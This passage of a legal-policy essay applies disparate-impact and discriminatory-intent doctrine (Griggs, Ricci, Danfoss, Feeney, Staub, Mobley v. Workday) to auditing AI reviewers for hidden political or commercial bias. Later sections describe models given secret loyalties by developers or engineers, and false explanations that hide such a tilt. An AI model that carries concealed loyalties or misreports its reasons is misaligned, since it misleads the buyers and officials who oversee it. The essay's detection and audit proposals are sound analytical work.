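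The U.S. Supreme Court said that this does not require a finding of intent, only a "strong inference" of it. In Justice Alito's example, a court can infer a racial motive if simulations using a state's own criteria yield many maps with majority-Black districts and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them. In 2023, the Court had refused to make Alabama's race-neutral simulations the test for every Section 2 case.

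Kagan's dissent explains why the example may rarely help anyone. She imagines a circular county, 90 per cent Black, that forms one district of a state whose other five districts are 90 per cent white. Black residents vote for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the county into six slices, puts each in a different mostly white district, and says it wanted six safe Republican seats. The challengers' map must also have six safe Republican seats, so it cannot contain a majority-Black district. The map proposed in Louisiana had the same problem, because it would have put a Republican incumbent in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

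The majority is right that a map can't show whether the mapmaker had race or party in mind when the two coincide almost perfectly. But courts still have to decide which side loses when the evidence is unclear. *Castaneda* put that risk on the state, which knew how it had chosen its grand jurors, while *Alexander* and *Callais* put it on the challengers. If the state can also include its partisan aims in the baseline used to judge its map, the map will easily look neutral.

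The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) says that *Callais* significantly narrowed the claims voters can bring. An article in Just Security, an online journal, argues that the ruling reduced Section 2 to the Constitution's existing ban on deliberately weakening minority votes. Soon after the ruling, Louisiana's governor suspended the state's House primaries so that legislators could draw a new map, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. In Mississippi, Black voters had won a case that should have led to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* undid that victory.

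### Neutral maps for an AI model

Tender rules can limit an AI reviewer's choices as districting criteria limit a legislature's. The rules may require the reviewer to consider price, quality and delivery time without fixing the weight of each. An investigator can generate 10,000 sets of weights that the rules allow, score the bids in 100 past tenders with each set, and count how many tenders company A wins. Suppose A wins 40 on average, and always between 31 and 48. If the AI reviewer awarded A 61, none of the 10,000 sets, applied to every tender, can explain that result.

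The model may have used different weights each time, stressing price when A was cheap and quality when A was expensive. Each decision would still follow the rules. A neutral reviewer might also change the weights between tenders, but not in a way that keeps favouring A. If the weights varied at random, A would still win about 40 tenders, with a standard deviation of at most 4.9, so 61 wins would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number.

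This method also works for the technical standard with no company name in it. The investigator needs engineers to list the standards that would meet the ministry's stated needs, and she should not tell them which company she suspects. She then works out which companies could comply with each standard and counts how often the model picks one that shuts out A's rivals.

Political summaries are harder to judge because people disagree about what makes them fair, as they do about electoral maps. A summary of a debate could give each side equal space, or divide the space by public support or by strength of evidence. A model can look fair by one of these standards and biased by the others. One practical baseline is to have writers chosen by each party summarise the same hundred bills as the model. The investigator can then see whether the model's summaries fall within the range of theirs or favour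 one party more than that party's own writers do.

Whoever sets the criteria can decide the result. A developer allowed to count "works well with our other products" as a neutral criterion could build a preference for its own cloud service into the baseline, so that it would no longer show up as bias, as happens with a partisan goal under *Callais*. The buyer should therefore fix the criteria before anyone sees the model's choices, and leave out any goal that is itself the suspected favouritism.

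AI developers currently write many of the tests for political bias themselves. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides. It rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94 per cent of the pairs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 per cent. Anthropic published the method, so others can repeat it, and did not rank its own model first. But it chose the topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. The method also counts similar answers as fair, which is wrong if one side's claim is false.

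### Federal purchasing rules

A government can write the criteria into its contracts for AI models, but a faction runs that government. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

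The order gives a few examples of bias, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and other historical figures when it made pictures of them. A single output like this can be plainly wrong, so nobody needs statistics to object to it. The examples don't help anyone find a model that gives only defensible answers but leans the same way in thousands of them.

The December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, is titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* and relies mainly on documents. At a minimum, a vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model and its training, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask about the model's standing instructions, the changes the vendor made after the first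 stage of training, and the results of any bias tests. The guidance sets no statistical threshold like the two or three standard deviations used in discrimination cases, and it provides no set of neutral outputs with which to compare a model's answers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected in *President Trump's War on "Woke AI" Is a Civil Liberties Nightmare* (2025) that the government was using its buying power to push its own ideology into AI models. The order's wording supports this complaint, because the only dogma it names is one that the president's opponents are more likely to hold. A vendor that wants contracts could reasonably conclude that it is less risky for a model to lean toward the president's side.

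A more basic criticism is that no model can be neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers make political choices even when they select data or decide which questions a model will refuse. It also argues that they can get closer to neutrality, for example by having the model present several reasonable views. That seems right, and an agency does not need a standard of perfect neutrality to reject a model whose answers are far outside the reasonable range.

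The ban on encoding judgments also depends on the developer's intent. A developer whose model picked up its lean from training data would not breach that part of the order, however strong the lean was. A developer that deliberately built in a loyalty to a company or politician and hid it from users would breach it, but the agency would look for evidence of the loyalty mostly in documents the developer itself had written.

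## Effects that must be justified, with or without intent

A developer whose model picked up a political lean from its training data has not broken a rule against deliberate bias. Employment law had a similar gap in the 1960s, when some employers replaced openly racist rules with test and diploma requirements that kept out many of the same people. The doctrine of disparate impact closed part of that gap by making employers justify such requirements whatever their intent. The Justice Department now argues that the federal government has applied this doctrine unconstitutionally for decades. Meanwhile, a judge in California is letting job applicants use it to challenge an AI screening tool.

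### A power station in North Carolina

Until 1965, Black employees at Duke Power's Dan River station could work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company then dropped that rule, but on 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests, as well as have a high-school diploma, for any job outside the labour department. In 1960, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees hired before the company required diplomas continued to do their jobs well without them.

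The lower courts found that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose, but in *Griggs* the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to job ability. An employer could keep such a requirement only by showing business necessity, and Duke Power had never studied whether its tests or diploma requirement predicted good work.

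The Court made these claims much harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At the company's Alaskan salmon canneries, most workers on the canning lines were Filipino or Alaska Native, and most of those in better-paid jobs were white. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this contrast did not make a prima facie case, because a company does not hire its machinists and bookkeepers from the canning line. The workers had to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. The company then only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate.

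Congress reversed the rule on the burden of proof in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made employers prove business necessity. Claimants must still identify a particular practice, unless the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". In that case, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The wording of this exception fits neural networks well.

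*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended the theory to housing. A Dallas nonprofit complained that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers effects as well as intent. It also required "robust causality", meaning that claimants must trace the disparity to the defendant's policy. Defendants, it said, must be allowed to explain the interests their policies serve. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the nonprofit had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

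### One test in three steps

Suppose a parcel company gives a written test to 1,000 people who want to be drivers, and 300 of the 600 white applicants pass but only 140 of the 400 Black applicants. The claimants must first show that the test causes a disparity. Federal agencies have a rule of thumb for this in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which they adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group:

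Black pass rate ÷ white pass rate = 35% ÷ 50% = 70%

The company's test therefore fails the four-fifths rule. The gap is also 4.7 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. If 10,000 people in each group took a test and 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other passed, the ratio would be an acceptable 90 per cent, even though the gap would be about seven standard deviations. The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98 per cent of one group and 92 per cent of another pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 94 per cent, but the second group fails four times as often.

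The company must next prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, usually with a validation study. Suppose it gives the test to 200 drivers it hired before the test existed. Those who pass misdeliver 0.5% of their parcels, and those who fail misdeliver 1%. This is good evidence because customers report missing parcels whatever supervisors think of the driver. Supervisors' ratings would be weaker evidence because they might be biased themselves.

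Even if the test is job-related, the claimants can win by showing that the company refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs equally well and produce a smaller disparity. Suppose the test has a map-reading part and a vocabulary part, and only the map-reading part predicts misdeliveries. The company could score only that part and set the pass mark so that 440 people still pass.

| What the company scores | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of the rates |
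|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 70% |
| Map reading only | 276 of 600 (46%) | 164 of 400 (41%) | 89% |

If the company kept testing vocabulary anyway, it would lose the case. Few real alternatives are this cheap, so lawyers argue about how much extra cost or lost accuracy an employer has to accept.

A less discriminatory alternative is often easier to find when the challenged practice is an algorithm. Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build several models that predict equally well but affect groups differently, and that companies should have a duty to search for the less discriminatory ones.

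### Two readings of the same rule

*Griggs* supports two accounts of why Duke Power lost. The first is that the exclusion itself was the wrong. The company kept Black workers out of good jobs with requirements that did not help it choose better employees, and those workers would have lost just as much if every manager had been blameless. The second is that the useless requirements suggested a discriminatory motive. A company that segregated its workforce until 1965, and introduced tests on the day segregation became illegal, probably knew what the tests would do. On this account, disparate impact let the courts act against intentional discrimination when nobody could prove the intent.

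Justice Kennedy used both ideas in *Inclusive Communities*, where he wrote about removing arbitrary barriers and counteracting "disguised animus". The two readings often, but not always, lead to the same result.

| Situation | If the effect is the wrong | If the effect is evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| A useless test excludes one group | The employer loses | The employer probably loses, because the test has no innocent purpose |
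| The employer proves that it kept the useless test out of habit | The employer still loses | The employer should win |
| An equally good test would exclude fewer people | The employer loses if it refuses to switch | The employer loses, because its refusal suggests that it wanted the effect |
| The better test costs somewhat more | The employer may lose | The employer wins, because cost explains the refusal |

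The choice matters most for AI. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, describe a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. The model does not use race, but it does use where people shop, bank and live, all of which are associated with race. It could reject far more Black applicants even though nobody at the lender wanted that. The lender must justify the model under the first reading, but may have nothing to answer for under the second, because there is no motive to expose. Banks and colleagues consider the search for intent unworkable with such systems, and call disparate impact the main framework that can address the disparities these systems produce.

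However, disparate impact theory has never been as powerful as its critics or supporters suggest. In *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), Selmi found that disparate impact claims had seldom succeeded except against written tests.

### Firefighters in New Haven

In June 2026 the Justice Department adopted the second reading, using *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as its main example. In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams for promotion. These were the results for the lieutenant candidates.

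| Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate as a share of the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 (58%) | |
| Black | 19 | 6 (32%) | 54% |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 (20%) | 34% |

The department had eight vacancies, and the ten candidates who scored high enough to fill them were all white. The city feared a lawsuit from minority candidates and threw out these results and those of an exam for captains. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued.

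The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who had sued. It held that an employer that discards a test because of the race of those who passed commits disparate treatment, unless it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact suit. New Haven had no such basis. Minority candidates passed at well below four-fifths of the white rate, so they could have made a prima facie case, but the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally good alternative. There were also so few candidates that the gap between the Black and white pass rates on the lieutenants' exam was only 1.9 standard deviations.

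Justice Scalia agreed, but added that the Court had only postponed the harder question of how Congress can pass a law that pushes employers to discriminate by race if the Constitution forbids the government to do so.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) answers Scalia's question as it applies to the EEOC's guidelines. The office, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit will adjust its decisions until the racial figures look right. New Haven did roughly that. The office reasons that because the government may not discriminate by race, the government also may not pressure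 employers to do so.

The opinion reads three limits into the statute to avoid striking it down. First, an employer can prove business necessity by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts should presume that common selection methods are job-related. Second, claimants must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and must state facts that make this plausible when they first sue. Third, they must offer an alternative that would cause less disparity and work equally well, including in cost. If the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. Under these limits, the parcel company would lose over its vocabulary test only if the evidence on map reading was beyond serious dispute.

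The worry about employers' incentives is reasonable. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 documents or facts that the 1978 guidelines treat as essential in one kind of validation study, and an employer might find it cheaper to hire by quota than to assemble them. The Supreme Court had already warned in *Inclusive Communities* that liability based only on a statistical disparity could lead to quotas.

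But *Ricci* is a weaker example than it seems, because New Haven lost. The ruling penalises employers that overreact to a disparity, which counteracts the incentive the opinion describes. The opinion responds in a footnote that the city's conduct shows how strong the pressure was even without real liability. That may have been true in 2003, but employers have known since 2009 that discarding a sound test is also risky. The *Ricci* majority added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Dropping a useless vocabulary section at that stage does not take a promotion away from anyone.

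The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the selection methods that courts should presume to be job-related, but the Supreme Court stopped Duke Power from using both. The opinion suggests that Duke Power may well have discriminated on purpose, and the date of the new tests supports that suspicion. But the justices accepted the finding that the company had not, and still ruled against it.

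The 1991 Act also raises a difficulty for a standard of "convenient, or helpful", which is at least as lenient as the one in *Wards Cove*. Congress declared in the Act that it was restoring the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other cases before *Wards Cove*. The opinion also borrows Scalia's suggestion that the theory could survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. Scalia doubted that the statute could be read this way, because the statute gives employers no good-faith defence.

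### What the opinion changes

An opinion from this office is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) says that this one binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, and that private claimants and state agencies can still sue over effects. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), describe the opinion as reaching beyond the EEOC, but say nobody outside the executive branch has to give it any weight. They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, and that the opinion offers no evidence that disparate impact forces employers to discriminate.

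The practical effect is still large. The EEOC had already dropped its pending disparate-impact cases in 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, and it no longer investigates such complaints. In October 2026 it submitted for White House review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those parts probably include the four-fifths rule. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. That could harm future claims more than any change in the legal test, since a claimant who cannot find out how many people in each group applied and passed cannot complete the first step.

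Some states are instead defending disparate impact. National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 calling it lawful and enforceable. Illinois and New York have written it into their employment statutes, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Concludes The EEOC's “Disparate Impact” Framework Unconstitutional* (2026). A company that hires nationwide may therefore have to justify a test in Chicago even if federal officials would ignore its use in Dallas.

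Banks and colleagues think the greater danger, which will outlast the current administration, is that the Supreme Court could decide that the Constitution forbids attention to racial outcomes. A developer looking for a less discriminatory alternative might then face a discrimination claim for choosing the model with the smaller racial gap from two equally accurate ones, even though neither model uses anyone's race.

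The Supreme Court has not ruled on the opinion, but it has taken a case about the reverse problem, alleged intent without an overall disparate effect. Montgomery County, Maryland, screens pupils for selective middle-school programmes partly by comparing them with others from families with similar incomes, then holds a lottery. A group of mostly Asian American parents says the county designed this system to admit fewer Asian Americans. *Supreme Court Takes Up Race-Neutral School Admissions Case* (African American News & Issues) reports that the lower courts rejected the claim, noting that Asian Americans still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. On 19 October 2026 the justices agreed to decide whether a claimant who alleges intent must also show that the group's share of those admitted is smaller than its share of applicants. *Can Public Schools Try to Boost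 Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) explains that two federal appeals courts require this and two do not.

The requirement may be wrong. For example, a group that makes up 30 per cent of applicants might have won half the places under the old rules and win 35 per cent under new ones. Its share of places would still exceed its share of applicants, even if someone had changed the rules in order to take places from it. A reviewer biased against an excellent supplier could hide its bias in the same way, because the supplier might still win more contracts than most of its rivals.

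### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in February 2023. He blamed the software company for his job rejections, not the employers that used its platform. The case has become the main American test of a disparate impact claim against an AI hiring tool.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to exclude anyone. She allowed the claims about the tools' effects to proceed. Workday had argued that it only supplied software, but Lin accepted that it could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, as Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants.

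In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim, which allowed applicants aged 40 or over to receive notice of the suit and join it. Claimants need relatively little evidence at that stage, and the judge can later split up the group if its members' cases differ too much.

Workday then asked Lin to dismiss parts of an amended complaint. She refused most of the request on 22 June 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Claims under California's discrimination law can go ahead even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains that the claimants allege Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only on procedural grounds.

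She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at race, age or disability, and that its customers make the hiring decisions. Looking only at qualifications does not rule out disparate impact, because an unbroken work history looks like a qualification but may exclude people who were ill.

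On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the claimants' allegations are true, so Lin has not decided whether the tools disadvantage any group or whether Workday could justify them.

The June opinion from Washington is unlikely to end the case. It does not bind Lin or affect California law, and a footnote sets age claims aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The age claim still has weaknesses. An employer can defend an age disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the federal age law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over effects, although neither court's rulings bind Lin.

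### "Trust us"

If the applicants show a disparity and Workday's own engineers cannot explain why the software gave certain people low scores, the lack of an explanation must count against one side or the other.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst expected that applicants would often lose disparate impact cases over hiring models. Data mining is used to find whatever predicts the outcome its user cares about, so an employer can usually show that a model's scores correlate with good performance. Barocas and Selbst thought courts would tend to accept this as business necessity, even where the model had learned from the results of past discrimination.

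Selmi thinks this underrates what the law demands. The employer must prove that its criteria relate to the job, which it can hardly do without knowing what they are. Selmi argues that "trust us" is no defence, so an employer must offer more than the algorithm's sophistication or the vendor's reputation. Courts have never accepted a written test's complexity as an excuse for not justifying it.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a correlation is enough to show that a score is job-related. If a score predicted misdeliveries among drivers the parcel company had hired without using it, the company would have real evidence of job-relatedness, even if nobody could explain the score. Selmi's argument is much stronger where the employer has no such study, or where the model only predicts which people past managers liked. An unexplained model is also open to challenge at the third step. If the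 claimants' expert can build a simpler model that predicts as well with a smaller disparity, the employer has little reason to keep the original.

Opacity hurts claimants less than one might expect at the first step, because the clause about inseparable elements lets them challenge a model as a whole. The Justice Department's reading would shift the advantage back to employers. If courts presumed that selection procedures are job-related, employers could come close to defending a model just by asking the court to trust them.

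In *The Future of Disparate Impact*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, VerBruggen (2026) calls the opinion a compelling vision of reform but thinks AI needs something more, because hiring algorithms can discriminate without being instructed to. He would make a challenger prove that an algorithm uses factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it turns job-related factors into proxies for a protected trait. In return, the algorithm would have to be open to audit and give assessments of applicants that people can understand. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a language model's explanation can omit what changed its answer, as in the hint experiment.

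### Danfoss and the secret supplements

European judges dealt with unexplained decisions long before hiring software existed. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid men and women in the same grade the same basic wage, but added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew what they earned, but not how much came from each criterion. Their union collected wage data on 157 workers over several years and found that men earned on average 6.85 per cent more than women.

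In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women's average pay is lower than men's. Otherwise women could never enforce their right to equal pay, because only the employer knew how it had set pay supplements.

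The court also considered how an employer could respond. If pay supplements for the quality of work systematically favoured men, the employer must have misused that criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work would be generally worse. If "flexibility" meant willingness to work irregular hours, which may be harder for people caring for children, the employer had to show that it mattered for the particular job. Length of service needed no special justification.

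*Danfoss* shifts the burden of persuasion to the employer that created the opacity, so the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This European rule goes further than American law, under which a court can hold an employer's silence against it, as the Supreme Court did with Texas in *Castaneda*.

Later judgments kept the rule narrow. In *Royal Copenhagen* (1995), a pottery paid its workers by the piece. The court held that a difference in average pay between two groups was not enough by itself to show discrimination, because it might reflect how much each person produced. In 2001 the court considered the case of Susanna Brunnhofer, who worked for an Austrian bank and compared her pay with that of one male colleague. It said she would normally have to prove that they did equal work, because a single comparison does not show a pattern.

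Job applicants have even less help. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job in Germany and never got an interview. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired or why, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

European legislators have since strengthened the rule on pay. Under a 2023 directive, which member states had to adopt by June 2026, an employer that breaks certain pay transparency duties must generally prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not first shown a gap in average pay.

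### Could anyone owe an explanation for a factional tilt?

Equal-pay law does not protect a company that keeps losing tenders or a political party whose bills get unflattering summaries, but other laws can also impose a duty to explain. Public buyers in the European Union must already tell a losing bidder why it lost and, on request, describe the advantages of the winning bid. Each explanation covers only one decision, so a biased reviewer could give a plausible explanation for each of four hundred decisions. A rule modelled on *Danfoss* would require an explanation of the pattern across those decisions.

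The rule cannot apply to AI systems unchanged, because the European court assumed that women's work is as good as men's on average. Nobody can assume that two companies' bids are equally good or that two parties' speeches are equally accurate. A disparity should therefore require justification only when it appears among cases that independent raters have already judged equal.

A ministry could write such a trigger into its contract for an AI reviewer. If the reviewer chose one company in more than 60 per cent of at least 200 equal pairs, the developer would have to explain why. With 200 pairs, a neutral reviewer would exceed that limit for a given company about one time in 500. If the ministry watched 50 companies, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly one in ten, which is tolerable when the developer only has to give an explanation.

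The developer could answer by naming a quality that the judges missed and showing that it predicts the choices in new pairs. It could also show that swapping the companies' names makes no difference, although a reviewer that favours a technical standard only one company can meet would also pass that test. The model's own account should not count, however fluent. If the developer has no good answer, the ministry can look for an alternative, such as another model that is as good at picking suppliers who deliver on time but splits the equal pairs evenly. It would not need to find out whether anyone had planted the tilt.

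The Justice Department's worry about quotas also applies here, and more strongly to parties than to companies. A developer that had to explain every difference between two parties might train its fact-checker to mark equal numbers of false statements on each side, regardless of what the politicians had said. Limiting the duty to cases that independent judges consider equal removes most of this pressure, because evening out the choices in those cases reduces accuracy only slightly. In the United States, a law that made developers justify how their models discuss politics would also face a First Amendment challenge. A purchasing contract for a tender reviewer avoids most of this legal problem.

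A refusal to explain would also be some evidence of intent, as on the second reading of *Griggs*. If a developer keeps a version that favours its own cloud service after the buyer has pointed to an equally good version that does not, the most natural explanation is that the developer likes the result, though this inference is weaker if the change would be expensive. A developer that had planted a secret loyalty would be more likely to offer a false explanation than none, so the buyer should withhold some equal pairs the developer has never seen and check the explanation against them.

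## Whose intent: records, model internals and secret loyalties

Suppose a ministry's AI reviewer keeps choosing company A over competitors with equal bids, and its developer has no good explanation. The developer's managers may have wanted A to win, or an engineer who owns shares in A may have arranged it without telling them. An official at the ministry may have written an instruction that makes the reviewer favor A. Or the model may have picked up the preference from its training data without anyone intending it. The reviewer's choices could be the same in all four cases, so an investigator has to look for intent elsewhere, mainly in records of how people built and changed the system.

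### The land in Arlington Heights

Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were Black. A nonprofit asked the village to rezone land reserved for single-family homes so that it could build 190 subsidised townhouses for tenants of all races, and the village refused. Justice Powell wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) that the refusal's heavier effect on Black people did not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The nonprofit had to prove that race was one of the village's reasons, though not necessarily the only one.

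Powell then listed the circumstantial evidence a court should examine. The first item is the decision's impact, which is occasionally so stark that it almost proves intent by itself. In 1957, for example, Alabama redrew the boundary of Tuskegee as a 28-sided figure that removed nearly all of the city's 400 Black voters and none of its white ones. Usually a court needs more evidence, such as a history of discriminatory decisions or a suspicious sequence of events. It also looks for departures from the usual procedure, a result that the decision-maker's usual criteria would not support, and statements in minutes and reports.

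Powell's example was a village that had always allowed apartments on a piece of land and stopped allowing them when it heard about plans for integrated housing. But Arlington Heights had zoned this land for single-family homes since 1959, followed its normal procedure, and applied an apartment policy it had used before. The nonprofit lost its constitutional claim, and the Court sent the case back for a decision under the Fair Housing Act.

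Most of Powell's list compares a decision with the decision-maker's own habits. That helps detect bias when it causes a sudden change, but it works poorly for an institution that has always been biased. If a village had kept out apartments for decades because of race, its latest refusal would be consistent with its past decisions.

AI developers change their models often, which gives an investigator many decisions to compare. Suppose company A became a developer's largest investor, and three weeks later the developer changed the rule that rewards its model during training. The developer skipped the usual review by a second engineer and released the new model although it scored worse on the developer's own accuracy test. Suppose also that the odds that someone meant to help A started at 1 to 50. If the timing, the skipped review and the release are each five times as likely if someone meant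 to help A as if no one did, the odds rise to 125 to 50, a probability of 71 per cent.

But evidence multiplies in this way only if the facts are independent. A rushed release could explain both the skipped review and the poor score. If those two facts together are no stronger evidence than one alone, the probability is only 33 per cent. An investigator should therefore find out whether the developer also skipped reviews for changes that did not benefit A.

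### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for 12 years. In 1971 she got the second-highest score on a civil service exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. State law ranked every veteran who passed an exam above all non-veterans, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men.

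Feeney lost 7–2 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing or reaffirming a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. It was therefore not enough that the legislators obviously knew how the veterans' preference would affect women. The Court accepted that inevitable harm can suggest an intent to cause it, but did not infer that intent here because the harm followed unavoidably from a legitimate wish to reward veterans, and the law also disadvantaged many men.

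One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the decision-maker would still want the policy if it did no harm. If as many women as men had served in the armed forces, Massachusetts would probably still have rewarded veterans, as it had since 1884. Justice Marshall, who dissented, was less sure that the legislators were indifferent to the harm. He pointed out that the state had for years exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the veterans' preference, and that these were mostly low-grade clerical jobs. He would have made the state prove that sex had played no part.

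A developer might train a model on trade magazines that praise company A because A advertises in them. If the developer knows about this bias but uses the magazines because they are cheap and well written, it accepts the bias in spite of its effect on A's rivals. If it rejects an equally good and cheap set of articles without the bias because A is an investor, it chooses the bias because of that effect.

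The word "reaffirming" matters for software because the developer has a chance to remove a known bias with each new version. *Feeney* also concerned a rule that did not mention sex, so it is a much weaker defense for a developer who knowingly keeps an AI reviewer that marks down bids for carrying a rival's name.

### A biased supervisor and an unbiased signature

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician in Illinois and an Army reservist who sometimes missed work for training. There was evidence that his two supervisors resented this. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, who ran human resources and had nothing against reservists, read his file and dismissed him.

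A jury found for Staub, but an appeals court reversed because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends the act to lead to a penalty, and the act is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning a sufficiently direct one. Buck's use of her own judgment did not prevent the supervisors' acts from being a proximate cause. Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The case arose under a statute that protects members of the armed forces, and the law firm Foley & Lardner describes that statute as very similar to Title VII.

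The hospital argued that an independent review should clear the employer, but the Court refused to make that a general rule. A review helps the employer if it finds that the dismissal was justified apart from the biased report.

An official who approves an AI reviewer's ranking is in much the same position as Buck. He can read A's bid, find it excellent and sign, but he would have found the rival's bid excellent too, so his approval does not remove the reviewer's bias. To judge independently, he would have to choose between the bids before seeing the ranking.

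*Staub* does not settle who would be liable for such a reviewer. The supervisors and Buck worked for the same hospital, whereas an engineer who tampers with a commercial model does not work for the ministry that buys it. The Court also left open whether the rule covers bias by co-workers who are not supervisors. An engineer who secretly serves a foreign state is also acting against the developer, and courts often decline to attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer he is betraying. The ruling is more useful for its account of how one person's motive can cause an outcome through someone who does not share it.

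### Four possible holders of intent

Experiments can narrow the search. If A's advantage disappears when the investigator removes the ministry's instructions, those instructions are part of the cause. If other customers' reviewers, built on the same model, also favour A, the cause is probably in the model. If the advantage appears in version 7 but not in version 6, the investigator can start with the developer's records from the weeks between the two versions.

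| Possible holder | What the outputs might show | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It helps A even when A's name is absent and only A's interests are at stake | The exact version, so that others can rerun it and inspect its internals |
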